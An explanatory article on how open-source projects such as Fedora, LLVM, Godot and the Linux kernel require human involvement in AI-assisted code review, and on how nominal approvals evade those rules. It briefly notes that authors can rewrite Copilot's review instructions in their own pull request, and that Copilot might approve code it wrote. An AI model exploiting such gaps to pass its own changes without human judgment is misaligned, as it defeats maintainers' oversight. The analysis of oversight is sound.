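# Human-in-the-loop rules for AI code review in open-source projects, and how they fail in practice

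## How open-source code review works and where AI enters it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read, reuse and improve. Most of them review incoming changes because these often come from people nobody in the project has met. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 75% of projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, required peer review of every contribution.

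Many projects now also use an AI reviewer, a language-model tool that reads a proposed change and reports problems or gives a verdict. GitHub sells one called Copilot code review, and the title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* gives an idea of the scale. Projects that allow these tools often keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part at a stated point before the AI's output takes effect.

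Code review does more than find bugs. Kamalı and colleagues count mentoring and spreading knowledge of a program's design among its purposes, and someone who has read a colleague's change can repair it after the colleague has left. Review also gives the project a named person who answers for accepting the change and whom others can ask about the decision. Even if an AI reviewer caught every bug, a person would still need to read the code to meet both needs.

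### One pull request from submission to merge

A small library that reads calendar files might crash whenever an event has no end time. A contributor who finds the cause writes a four-line fix that treats such an event as ending when it starts, adds a test, and opens a pull request on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted for review. It shows the old and new lines with the contributor's explanation.

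Next, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the proposed change. The library builds and every test passes, including the new one. Many projects delay human review until CI succeeds so that reviewers do not spend time on code that fails to build. Kamalı and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 90% of GitHub projects had CI set up.

Then a reviewer reads the change. On GitHub, anyone who can read the repository (the project's stored code and its history) may comment. A project can also name owners for particular files, and GitHub can automatically ask them to review pull requests that change those files. Here the reviewer is a regular contributor who knows the calendar format and sees that the fix works for a three o'clock meeting but not for an all-day event such as a birthday. Under the calendar standard, an all-day event with no stated end lasts the whole day. The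 author's test covered only a meeting, so CI could not catch the mistake.

GitHub gives the reviewer three options. "Comment" leaves feedback without accepting or refusing the change, "Approve" marks it as ready to merge, and "Request changes" identifies something the author should address first. In this example, the reviewer requests changes. The author adds a line for all-day events and a second test, CI runs again, and the reviewer approves.

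An approval records that a reviewer or maintainer has accepted a change, and a project's administrators can require approvals before merging. GitHub blocks authors from approving their own pull requests because, as the Software Sustainability Institute's *Reviewing a Pull Request* explains to trainees, a pull request is meant to have others review the work.

The last step is for a maintainer, who has authority to accept or reject changes to a project, to merge the change, which adds it to the project's main code. Before merging, the maintainer may consider issues the reviewer didn't address, such as whether other programs rely on the old behavior. In a small project, one person often reviews and merges a change within the same minute, but the two steps are still separate because a person can do either without the other.

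### The Linux kernel's version by email

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, follow much the same process by email. A contributor sends a patch, the kernel's equivalent of a pull request, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the part of the kernel it changes. CI systems may test the patch before a maintainer reads it. Other developers reply with comments, and the contributor sends revised versions until the responsible maintainer adds the patch to a separate copy of the code.

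From there the patch goes up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Torvalds can merge patches into the main kernel, but he directly chose just 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in release 2.6.38. For the rest he relied on the maintainers below him, who rely in turn on others. Kernel developers call this arrangement a "chain of trust."

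Kernel developers have no Approve button. They record who took part in trailers, which are standard lines at the end of a commit message, the note that stays with a change permanently. Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines the first two of these, and the third was a short-lived addition for AI:

- **Signed-off-by:** the signer certifies having written the patch or otherwise having the right to pass it on under an open-source license.
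- **Reviewed-by:** the reviewer states that they have carried out a technical review and know of no issue that should keep the patch out.
- **Assisted-by:** the author disclosed that an AI tool had helped to make the patch.

All of them appear in one small patch from July 2026. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, added two lines to one documentation file and removed six, so that contributors would write "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) instead of naming the model. The patch has Brauner's Signed-off-by line, Reviewed-by lines from three other developers, and a Signed-off-by line from Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation.

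Only about 10% of the changes in the 7.3 development cycle carried the trailer that Brauner shortened, and in October 2026 the kernel's leading maintainers agreed at their annual summit to drop it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

Corbet's line means something different from the three reviewers' lines. Someone who passes a patch along adds a Signed-off-by to certify its origin and show the route it took. They don't thereby state that they examined the code, as they would with a Reviewed-by. On GitHub, a reviewer who clicks Approve signals that the change is ready but doesn't say how they reached that view. Someone who offers a Reviewed-by without reading the patch has therefore made a false statement about their own work, whereas someone who clicks Approve without reading has been careless but has made no such statement.

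### What an AI reviewer does

Suppose the calendar library also uses Copilot code review. The tool starts when someone requests it as a reviewer or, if the project has turned on automatic reviews, when the author opens the pull request. It first reads the changed lines and the code around them. GitHub built it to also analyze the entire repository for context, along with any instructions the project has written for it, such as a security checklist.

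The surrounding code makes a large difference to the accuracy of a review. A tool given only the four new lines might report that they fail on an empty file, even though another function already rejects empty files. That report would be a false positive, meaning it describes a problem that does not exist.

The language model then searches the change for faults such as bugs, security holes and inconsistent style. Language models also report convincing faults that do not exist, so a well-designed reviewer filters the findings before anyone sees them. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026) describes this problem in Sashiko, an AI reviewer that covers many of the Linux kernel's mailing lists. Sashiko finds real bugs, but on difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs based on invented architectural details, which a maintainer has to spend time disproving. One way to filter out invented bugs is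 to run several models on each patch and compare their findings, as kernel developers do, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

On GitHub, Copilot usually returns a review in less than 30 seconds. It comments on particular lines, often with a fix the author can accept in a few clicks, and posts an overview that includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default the review has Comment status, so it does not count toward the approvals a project requires.

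A project can turn on a GitHub setting, now in public preview, that lets Copilot submit an approving review that satisfies the project's approval requirement just as a teammate's would. GitHub still advises users to check Copilot's feedback and add a human review.

Maintainers who rely on Copilot's reviews need to know their gaps. Copilot skips some files, including ones that list the outside packages a program depends on. Unless the project has turned on reviews of new commits, Copilot reviews each pull request once and doesn't check later changes until someone requests another review. If Copilot has already approved the pull request, GitHub cancels the approval when new commits arrive. Copilot also takes its instructions from the author's version of the code. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets an author change the instructions for the review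 of their own pull request.

### AI that writes and AI that reviews

An AI reviewer judges a change, while a coding agent is an AI system that writes code and may open pull requests itself. If the contributor who submitted the calendar fix had given the crash report to a coding agent and submitted its four lines, a person would have caught the mistake about birthdays in AI-written code. If the contributor had written the fix by hand and Copilot had caught the mistake, Copilot would have been acting as an AI reviewer.

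AI can both write and review the same change, and GitHub's products make this easy. Since August 2026, Copilot code review has been able to automatically review pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). The "Fix with Copilot" button on a review comment sends the finding to the coding agent, which can commit a repair to the same pull request. GitHub's tools may therefore write, review and correct a change before a person has read the code closely.

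Experienced developers also use AI to both write and review code. Linux Stans reported that in October 2026 Torvalds put a series of kernel patches in his own repository and explained that an AI coding assistant, under his direction, had written the code, the test programs and the first draft of the description, and had also done the review. An Assisted-by line on the patches would have disclosed that AI helped write them, but not who or what had reviewed them.

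### Where a rule can require a person

A project can require a person to take part at submission, during review or at the merge. Each stage involves a different role and leaves a different record.

| Point | Person | What a rule can require | Trace on GitHub | Trace in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Author | Read, understand and test the change, even if AI wrote it | The account that opened the pull request | Author's Signed-off-by |
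| During review | Reviewer | Examine the change and reach a view on it | Approve or Request changes | Reviewed-by |
| At merge | Maintainer | Decide whether the project takes the change | The account that merged it | Maintainer's Signed-off-by |

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, currently requires the human submitter to review all AI-written code before submitting it and to take full responsibility for it.

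Suppose a coding agent wrote the calendar fix described earlier. The contributor who submits it reads every line, runs the tests, looks up how all-day events work and can explain the result, which meets any reasonable rule for submission. But Copilot is the only reviewer, and the project counts its approval, so no person has taken part in the review. The contributor's care doesn't make up for this, because a rule at the review stage exists to get a second person's view.

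Suppose the author submits the agent's code without reading it, and a human reviewer studies it and finds the mistake about birthdays. The library may end up with good code. The reviewer has met a rule for reviewers, but the author has still broken a rule for authors and left the reviewer to do the work of understanding the change.

Even when the author and reviewer both do their part, the merge itself may not involve a person. A script may merge the fix as soon as CI passes and the approval is in place, so nobody decides at that moment whether the project wants it. If a maintainer clicks the merge button instead, a person has acted. Whether that is enough depends on whether the rule requires an action or a judgment, and many disagreements about human-in-the-loop rules come from this distinction.

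A sole arbiter is the only judge of whether a change is acceptable, while a final arbiter makes the deciding judgment, whoever else has advised. Linux kernel documentation names Torvalds as the final arbiter of all changes to the kernel, but he is far from the sole arbiter, since he hand-picked only 112 of 9,500 patches.

If a project forbids AI from being the sole arbiter, Copilot's approval of the calendar fix can count as long as a person also judges the fix, even before Copilot runs. If the project requires a human final arbiter, a person must make the final decision after any AI advice.

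A maintainer can have the final say on a change without having thought about it. If the maintainer of the calendar library reads Copilot's favorable overview and merges the fix without opening the code, the decision in effect rests on Copilot's assessment alone. This is a nominal approval, one that a person records without forming their own judgment of the change. It can result from haste or from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking and to miss problems it does not flag.

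People accepted code on trust long before AI reviewers existed. Torvalds merges thousands of patches he has not read, but a maintainer he can hold accountable chose to accept each one. If an AI review replaces that maintainer's judgment, the author may be the only person who has understood the change, or perhaps nobody has if a coding agent wrote it.

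## What the written rules require

Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by the software company Red Hat, limits what an AI reviewer may decide. Brooks (2025) set out the limit in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* in October 2025, on behalf of the Fedora Council, which governs the project. Reviewers may use AI for analysis and suggestions, but AI must not be the "sole or final arbiter" where a contribution calls for a "substantive or subjective judgment." Whether a nominal approval breaks this rule depends on how one interprets its wording.

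### Fedora's clause, phrase by phrase

Fedora's prohibition opens with "You MUST NOT." The policy takes its capitalized verbs from RFC 2119, an internet standards document that defines them. MUST NOT is an absolute ban, while SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for good reason. An earlier version read "an AI MUST NOT be the sole or final arbiter," according to a post in the Qubes OS forum thread *Fedora Council has approved the latest version of the AI-Assisted Contributions policy*. The adopted wording instead addresses the person using the tool, who can comply with the rule or break it.

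Because of the word "final", a project can break the clause even when people have judged the change. If two maintainers disagree and let a language model settle the dispute, the AI makes the deciding judgment, which the clause forbids.

The policy does not define "substantive or subjective judgment." Deciding whether Fedora should carry a new program is clearly subjective. Deciding whether a patch fixes a crash has a right answer, but it concerns the substance of the change, so "substantive" presumably covers it. The clause does exempt automated tools for "objective technical validation," and gives CI, automated testing and spam filtering as examples.

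An AI reviewer's bug report fits neither category neatly. Like a test result, a claim that a function crashes on empty input is true or false, but a language model may give a different answer when run again on the same code. A project could also run a language model in its CI system and show the result as a green or red mark beside the test results. The exemption depends on the kind of check, not where it runs, so a person would still have to judge the change if the model was assessing code quality.

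Spam filtering is an odd example of an objective check, but the Fedora Council named it in the exemption to address a problem raised in the forum discussion of its *Council Policy Proposal*. One participant observed that Fedora's email passes through a commercial filter whose vendor advertises its use of AI. If an email counts as a contribution, AI was already making the final decision on some contributions.

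The last sentence of the clause makes "the human contributor who authorizes the action" accountable for accepting a contribution, even when an automated system carries out the action. It does not require that person to read the contribution. Elsewhere, the policy makes the author fully accountable for the content.

### Three test cases

Fedora's rule allows an automated system to block a new version of a package without human review if CI shows that the package no longer builds, because checking whether a build succeeded requires no judgment. If a language model in the same system blocks the change because it rates the design as poor, a maintainer has to review the change and decide.

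In the next case, the package builds, an AI reviewer recommends accepting it, and the maintainer merges it without opening the change or the review. The AI was not the final arbiter, since a person took the last step. Whether it was the sole arbiter depends on what "arbiter" means. If an arbiter is someone who weighs the case, the AI was the only one, and the maintainer broke the rule. If an arbiter is whoever has the power to decide, the maintainer was one and complied. The first reading fits the words "judgment on a contribution" better, but an outsider who sees only the merge cannot tell whether the maintainer read the change. On either reading, the maintainer is accountable for the result.

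An automatic merge is harder to classify. If a maintainer's script merges a change once CI passes and a human reviewer has approved it, the merge is within the rule, because the reviewer has judged the change and the policy expressly allows an automated system to accept it. If the script instead waits for CI and an AI reviewer's approval, no person judges the individual change, and the AI is both the sole and final arbiter. The rule does not permit this, even though the maintainer who installed the script is accountable for every merge it makes.

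Some automatic merges need no AI. A maintainer might decide that a script may merge every minor update of a certain library if the tests pass. Arguably, the maintainer has then made the substantive judgment in advance for all such updates. The policy does not specify whether "authorizes the action" refers to switching on the script or to each merge. The largest systems of this kind are left to the Council, since initiatives that could greatly change how Fedora works, or multiply contributions to part of it, need a separate discussion there. According to a comment on a late draft in the *Council Policy Proposal* thread, this clause excludes fully automated systems from the policy so that the Council can judge them by other criteria.

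### From the draft to the adopted text

The first draft, which Brooks posted on September 25, 2025, set weaker limits on AI review. It let reviewers use AI to help with feedback but not "to wholly automate the review process," and said AI "should not" make the final decision on a contribution. Within days, several contributors objected to "should not." One thought somebody would probably use AI to make decisions within three weeks. According to LWN's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy*, Brooks then shortened the draft and adopted the RFC 2119 terms.

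The adopted clause is stricter than the draft because it forbids AI from being the sole judge as well as the final one. It is looser because it limits the ban to substantive or subjective judgments and exempts technical checks. It also adds a sentence about who is accountable for acceptance.

Fedora's draft AI policy made contributors responsible for reviewing, testing and understanding everything they submitted. The adopted policy has them vouch for a submission's quality, license compliance and usefulness, but lets them decide how to establish these. The change followed complaints that the draft assumed machine-made work was bad and human work was good. The same standard now applies to both, but no rule specifically requires contributors to read AI-written code before vouching for it.

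The Council also left "contribution" undefined. A participant in the *Council Policy Proposal* discussion defended this as a way to cover blog posts, documentation, design and public speaking as well as code. The ban on AI as arbiter therefore also applies to work that has no tests and where nearly every judgment is subjective.

### Objections from both sides

Mike McGrath, a Red Hat vice president, argued in the *Council Policy Proposal* thread that the rule went too far. He asked why Fedora should forbid a system from making decisions if someone had proved it 99.999% correct. If the concern was quality, he said, that was a technical problem and didn't need a policy. He thought a ban might needlessly delay work such as simple documentation updates and mass rebuilds, in which Fedora recompiles all its packages.

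The adopted exemption addresses part of this objection, since a package in a mass rebuild either compiles or doesn't. The 99.999% figure has no clear meaning for decisions such as which programs Fedora should carry, because experienced maintainers disagree about them and there is no agreed answer to score a machine against. McGrath's argument is strongest for questions that have a right answer but no simple test, such as whether a patch opens a security hole. An AI reviewer might eventually answer these more accurately than most maintainers, but Fedora's rule would still require a person. That requirement would then need a justification other than accuracy, such as keeping knowledge of the code within the project.

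Fedora has a process by which people earn the right to change packages. Jef Spaleta, the Fedora Project Leader, replied to McGrath that he did not think Fedora could establish the same trust in a system whose output varies from run to run, even one provably far more accurate than he would be himself. The objection need not be permanent, because Fedora could design a process for machines. Spaleta thought the policy left room for experiments toward such a process and wanted to revise the rules every year.

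Another participant raised Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. Article 22 is more relevant to the clause's separate ban on using AI to evaluate someone's standing in the community, for instance for funding or a leadership role, than to accepting code.

The opposite complaint was that the rule demands too little. A commenter in the Qubes OS thread *Fedora Council has approved the latest version of the AI-Assisted Contributions policy* joked that an AI could now review Fedora's code together with a pet fish, as long as the fish was the final arbiter. The commenter also described a more serious case, in which a very weak human arbiter keeps the AI from being the sole or final arbiter on paper, but the AI in effect decides. This can happen unintentionally, when a reviewer who is trying hard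 gets lost in a complicated change and starts routinely accepting whatever the AI recommends.

Fedora's rule limits the AI's role but does not specify what the human must do. The fish example does not get around it, because the rule's accountability sentence presupposes a human who authorizes acceptance. The commenter suggested stating who may review, which would be simpler than trying to exclude every form of automation. This would make clear that the reviewer must be human, but it would not prevent careless review.

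The *AI-assisted contribution policy* of Rocky Linux, another Linux distribution, credits Fedora and repeats the arbiter clause almost word for word, with the same exemption and sentence on accountability. It applies only to documentation. Automated checks can find a broken link or a formatting error in a manual page, but whether an explanation is correct and clear is a substantive judgment, so the exemption covers less of the work there than it does for code.

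Developers of Blender, a 3D graphics program, also considered the clause. The first version of the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* on Blender's developer forum copied it under the heading "Decision Making," but the second version has no such clause. The second version requires contributors to understand and manually review what they submit, and it mentions AI code review only as a way for authors to improve a change before submitting it.

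### LLVM's rule for authors

The policy of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires a "human in the loop", meaning that contributors must read and review all text and code from a language model before they ask anyone else in the project to review it. Contributors are fully accountable for this material and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM took some of its wording from Fedora's proposal, but unlike Fedora's final text, LLVM's policy explicitly requires contributors to read AI output.

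LLVM justifies its rule by the work that review takes. Its policy uses the term "extractive contribution," from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, for a change that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. When contributors submit AI output they haven't read, the maintainers have to read it for them. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers put into it.

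The policy also covers comments on pull requests, including those from AI reviewers. LLVM bans automated review tools that publish comments without human review, and agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. It allows opt-in review tools that keep a human in the loop. Copilot code review posts its comments directly to the pull request, so it would break this rule. A reviewer could run a similar tool privately, discard its false positives and post the valid findings.

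LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that uses language models and another tool to maintain the files for Bazel, a build system. The project's council approved that bot individually, and any further exception will depend on whether it is useful or merely takes up maintainers' time.

The rule in LLVM's AI policy governs what a reviewer posts, not how the reviewer reached a decision. It would not cover a reviewer who privately shows a pull request to an AI, receives a favorable verdict and then types a short approval by hand, because that reviewer has published no AI-generated text.

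### Godot's rule for approval

Godot (2026), an open-source game engine, announced that it would amend its contribution policy to require a human to review and approve every pull request before it is merged. Godot noted that this was already its practice and that the new text would only make it more explicit. Other planned amendments would ban autonomous agents, substantial pieces of AI-written code, and AI-generated text in communication between people. Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026) dates the announcement to June 30.

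Godot's rule is close to what the Qubes commenter asked for, because it specifies who must act. It also names two separate acts, review and approval. A maintainer who approves a pull request based on an AI's verdict breaks the rule, because they have not reviewed it. The rule does not specify how much reading counts as a review.

The three cases come out differently under the three rules:

| Project | CI blocks a change that fails to build | Maintainer accepts an AI verdict unread | Script merges on an AI's approval alone |
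|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora | Permitted by the exemption | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "sole arbiter" | Forbidden if the change needs a substantive or subjective judgment |
| LLVM | No rule in the AI policy | No rule if the verdict stays private | Forbidden, because an agent acts without a person's approval |
| Godot | No conflict, since nothing merges | Forbidden, because nobody reviewed the change | Forbidden |

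Godot's rule depends on reviewers' time, which is the project's scarcest resource. Its announcement describes pull request review as the engine's largest bottleneck, because contributions have multiplied while the number of qualified reviewers has stayed the same. Reviewers also get discouraged when their feedback goes to a machine instead of teaching someone who might become a maintainer. A duty to review everything could push tired reviewers toward quick approvals. To reduce the load, Godot also requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature or a major restructuring of the code.

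### What 281 policies ask for

Fedora and Godot are unusual in writing down what has to happen when a contribution is accepted. The broadest count of AI policies comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, who searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories still active in 2026. They looked for policies in dedicated files, contribution guidelines and instruction files for coding agents, then read the candidates to remove false matches. They found 245 repositories with a policy and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel and LLVM, for a total of 281.

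The three researchers then each classified a third of the policies on six dimensions, such as whether a policy permits AI-written code and how much human involvement it requires. To check consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels (90%).

Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. No policy states that accountability is unnecessary. For communication, 27.8% ban AI, about twice the share that explicitly permit it.

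These percentages are shares of the AI policies, and only about one in eight of the 2,000 repositories had such a policy. The 67.3% figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of popular projects require a person to be closely involved.

The figure also describes contributors rather than reviewers. Hora and colleagues count involvement as high when a policy expects the contributor to do tasks such as understanding, reviewing, testing and explaining the contribution. When the Rust Analyzer project requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI," it means the person submitting the code. Policies usually hold the contributor accountable too. Mastodon, the social network software, makes the human contributor solely responsible for a contribution, whereas Fedora also holds the person who accepts it accountable.

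None of the study's six dimensions covers what a reviewer or maintainer must do, so the study doesn't count the policies that govern reviewers. The ban on AI in communication comes closest, because Hora and colleagues include code reviews and feedback in it. Dark Reader, a browser extension, requires all comments and conversations to come from humans, which would bind reviewers as well as authors. DSPy, a programming framework for language models, forbids reviews from fully autonomous agents. These rules control who writes the comments, but a reviewer who obeys them can still take every opinion from an AI and reword it.

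The history of the policies suggests that projects have only begun to think about AI reviews. Hora and colleagues traced 92 dedicated policy files through 196 commits and found 31 commit messages that clearly explained a change. Here too, most concerned authors' duties, and only two concerned AI-generated reviews. The sample is small, and a project may change a rule without explaining why.

Manita and Amari (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison, *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, which coded the policies of six organizations, including LLVM, the Apache Software Foundation and the plotting library matplotlib. In the human oversight category, they recorded reviewer scrutiny for only one, the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software. None of the six treats review, merging or the period after a merge as a time to assess risk.

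Some projects exempt maintainers from rules that bind everyone else. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied 209 projects and found five, including the terminal program Ghostty and the data library Polars, that let maintainers or other trusted contributors use AI at their own discretion. They are exempt because they have a record of good judgment. As a result, the people who accept changes also have the fewest written limits on how they use AI.

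Reviewers may have duties under other documents. A project can require approvals in its general contribution guide, and the Linux kernel's definition of Reviewed-by applies whether or not the reviewer used AI. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines 67 projects and communities and describes some as "quality-first", meaning that they restate their existing standards for quality and reviewability instead of writing special rules for AI. Others prohibit AI contributions, and still others permit them within set boundaries and hold a person accountable. A project with no clause on AI reviewers may therefore expect its ordinary review rules to suffice.

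### Why projects wrote these rules

Robles and German also counted the reasons projects give for their AI policies. They combined 118 policies from an earlier study by Hora and Robbes with a list of 106 that volunteers had collected, and removed 15 duplicates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first classified the policies, and the researchers checked every case by hand. They found 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions and 34 that regulate them. Projects that simply permit AI gave no reasons.

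| Reason | Projects that prohibit AI (42) | Projects that regulate AI (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| Contributor must understand the code | – | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Author must certify the right to submit the code | 15 | – |
| Community trust or dialogue between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |
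| Ethics, including labor and environment | 8 | – |
| Security | 3 | – |

A dash means that Robles and German list no such reason for that group. They chose the projects for variety, so the numbers show which reasons recur but not how common each is across open source. Many of the projects also appear in the larger study by Hora and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Projects that ban AI contributions and projects that regulate them both worry most about maintainers' time and the quality of submissions. They disagree about whether the contributor can fix the problem. Projects that regulate AI object much less if the contributor understands the code and can defend it. Zig's developers, who ban AI contributions to the programming language, see a loss even when the code is good. They review a newcomer's first changes partly to help that person become a future colleague,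 and that effort is wasted if the newcomer has learned nothing.

The reasons in the table concern AI-written changes from outside the project, which explains why the duties fall so heavily on authors. A project worried about a flood of unread submissions will make authors read them first, but has no particular reason to regulate the maintainer who decides whether to accept them. Nothing in the table refers to a reviewer who trusts an AI too much. Robles and German do address maintainers in their recommendations. They would let projects use AI to sort, summarize, test and analyze changes, but say decisions to accept or reject them must stay "under human stewardship."

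### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty as the Fedora Council. Manita and Amari describe Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, interpret its output and intervene. They note, citing the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that the Act does not define what separates meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping. They compare the Act with open-source policies to analyze governance, not to give legal advice, and the comparison does not establish that the Act applies to a project's AI reviewer.

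Manita and Amari conclude that LLVM asks for more than Article 14, because the Act requires the capacity for oversight while LLVM requires contributors to show understanding. They overstate one part of LLVM's rule, reporting that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. LLVM writes that contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review," and only discourages passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model. LLVM does require people to read AI output, which goes beyond being able to oversee it, so a weaker form of their conclusion holds.

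LLVM's reading duty falls mainly on a change's author, but the person who oversees an AI reviewer is usually the maintainer who receives its advice, so Fedora's clause is the closer parallel. A maintainer who can read the AI's comments, disagree with them and refuse to merge has the capacity that Article 14 calls for, even if they accept every recommendation unread. Fedora also requires a named person to answer for the acceptance, and on the stricter reading of "sole arbiter", that person must also have judged the change.

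## How projects check and enforce the rules

Hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab can block a change until a particular account approves it, but they cannot check whether the account's owner evaluated the change themselves. Projects that require human judgment have to enforce that rule through what people disclose and what others notice.

### What the hosting sites can require

On GitHub, administrators can protect a branch, which is a separate line of development such as the project's main code. A protected branch accepts only changes that meet the administrators' conditions, usually a minimum number of approvals.

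Administrators can also require approval from the owner of the changed files, whom GitHub calls a code owner. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes this option and two others that deal with code added after an approval. GitHub can dismiss an approval as stale if the change has been modified since the reviewer approved it, and it can require someone other than the person who pushed the latest code to approve it. Without the last two options, an author could get a harmless change approved and then add code that no reviewer has seen.

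GitLab, which calls a pull request a merge request, reserves most of these controls for paying customers. On the free tier, any user with at least the Developer role can approve a change, but it can be merged without approval, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*. A project on that tier may have a written rule that a person must approve every change, but its maintainers have to remember to follow it. On the paid tiers, a project can set how many approvals a change needs and who must give them, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*.

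Required approvals can have exceptions. Since version 18.2, GitLab has let organizations exempt chosen bots and access tokens from their approval policies, for routine jobs such as automatic version updates. An outsider who reads an approval policy therefore also needs to know which accounts can bypass it.

None of these settings requires an approver to open the changed files. Administrators can also turn the settings off, so the settings protect a project more from mistakes and outsiders than from its own leaders.

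### When an AI reviewer's approval counts

An earlier version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* said that Copilot always left a "Comment" review. On September 1, 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets Copilot's approvals count (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can control the setting for an enterprise, an organization or a repository, and can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The calendar library's administrators could let Copilot approve corrections to the manual but not changes to the code that calculates dates.

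If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, a change can meet the requirement without a human reviewer. If it requires two, at least one must come from another account. A project that counts Copilot's approvals could still have a person approve sensitive code by naming that person as the code owner of those files and requiring the owner's approval.

GitHub has a separate restriction for changes that its coding agent, Copilot, writes. When Copilot finishes a task and requests a review from the person who assigned it, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve the change, according to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*. This keeps one person from both requesting a change and approving it. However, GitHub's instructions for Copilot approvals list no exception for code that Copilot wrote. If none applies, Copilot could give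 the required approval for its own code.

A project with a human-in-the-loop rule can leave Copilot's approvals off so that Copilot's opinion doesn't count toward the merge requirement. Reviewers will still see that opinion in the overview, and the setting doesn't affect how much weight they give it.

GitLab's own AI reviewer, Duo Code Review, began as a tool that only gave feedback, which users could mark as resolved without fixing anything, according to *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, a proposal on GitLab's public issue tracker. The proposal would let Duo approve changes or request more work, and let organizations require Duo's approval before a merge. A project could then require approval from both Duo and a person, so either could block a change. Duo's approval would not replace the person's in that case, although the person might still approve whatever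 Duo had approved.

### What one approval record can prove

Suppose the calendar library leaves Copilot's approvals off and requires one human approval. Copilot reviews the corrected fix and assesses it as ready. Six minutes later a reviewer clicks Approve and writes "Looks good, thanks," and a maintainer merges the change. Anyone can see these events on the pull request's page.

| Public record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
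|---|---|---|
| Approval from a named account | Someone, or a program with access to the account, recorded an approval | Whether the account's owner read the change |
| Approval six minutes after Copilot's review | The order of events and the time between them | How long the reviewer spent reading, and whether they had read the code earlier |
| "Looks good, thanks" | The account posted a favorable comment | Why the reviewer thought the change was good |
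| Copilot's favorable assessment | The reviewer could have seen it before approving | Whether they did, and whether it influenced them |
| An Assisted-by trailer on the commit | The author disclosed that AI helped with the change | Whether AI also helped the reviewer |

A reviewer who spent the six minutes reading the code and checking the calendar standard before agreeing with Copilot would leave the same record as one who gave nominal approval after reading only Copilot's assessment.

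A reviewer who approves a 2,000-line change 20 seconds after the author opens it almost certainly didn't read it in that time, though they may have studied an earlier draft. A specific comment, such as one about how the fix handles birthdays, suggests that someone examined the relevant lines. But the reviewer could have copied it from a private conversation with a language model, so it doesn't prove independent judgment.

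The Linux kernel's Reviewed-by trailer gives the project clearer grounds to complain if the reviewer never examined the patch, but an outsider still cannot tell from the trailer whether the reviewer did.

An approval from Copilot itself is easier to identify, because GitHub records it as Copilot's. A project that accepts these approvals can therefore find every change that no person approved. If a project forbids them, reviewers may click Approve because Copilot recommended it, and the records will show a human approval. The ban may still be worthwhile, since it gives a person the chance to stop a bad change, but a complete set of human approvals is weak evidence that people are judging the changes.

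To learn more, a project would have to question the approvers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes tests of understanding like this for a different setting.

### Penalties for breaking the rules

Projects have written many penalties for careless use of AI into their policies. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against "AI slop" (low-quality AI output produced in bulk) in the 281 policies they studied.

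| Countermeasure | Number | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require permission before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Other measures | 17 | 9.0% |

The percentages are shares of the countermeasures, and a policy can contain several. The 91 closure rules come from at most 91 policies, just under a third of the total. Hora and colleagues counted the countermeasures that projects threaten, but not how often maintainers closed a pull request or banned someone under these rules. They leave whether people follow the policies to future research.

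Some of the penalties are severe. OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, may ban people who submit poor AI-generated work. Ghostty puts offenders on a public list that blocks all their future contributions and that other projects can consult. Vitest, a testing tool, has a milder measure. Its maintainers label a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to have come entirely from AI, and close it after three days unless a person responds. This can catch an unattended agent, but a reply doesn't prove understanding any more than an approval does, since an agent can write the reply.

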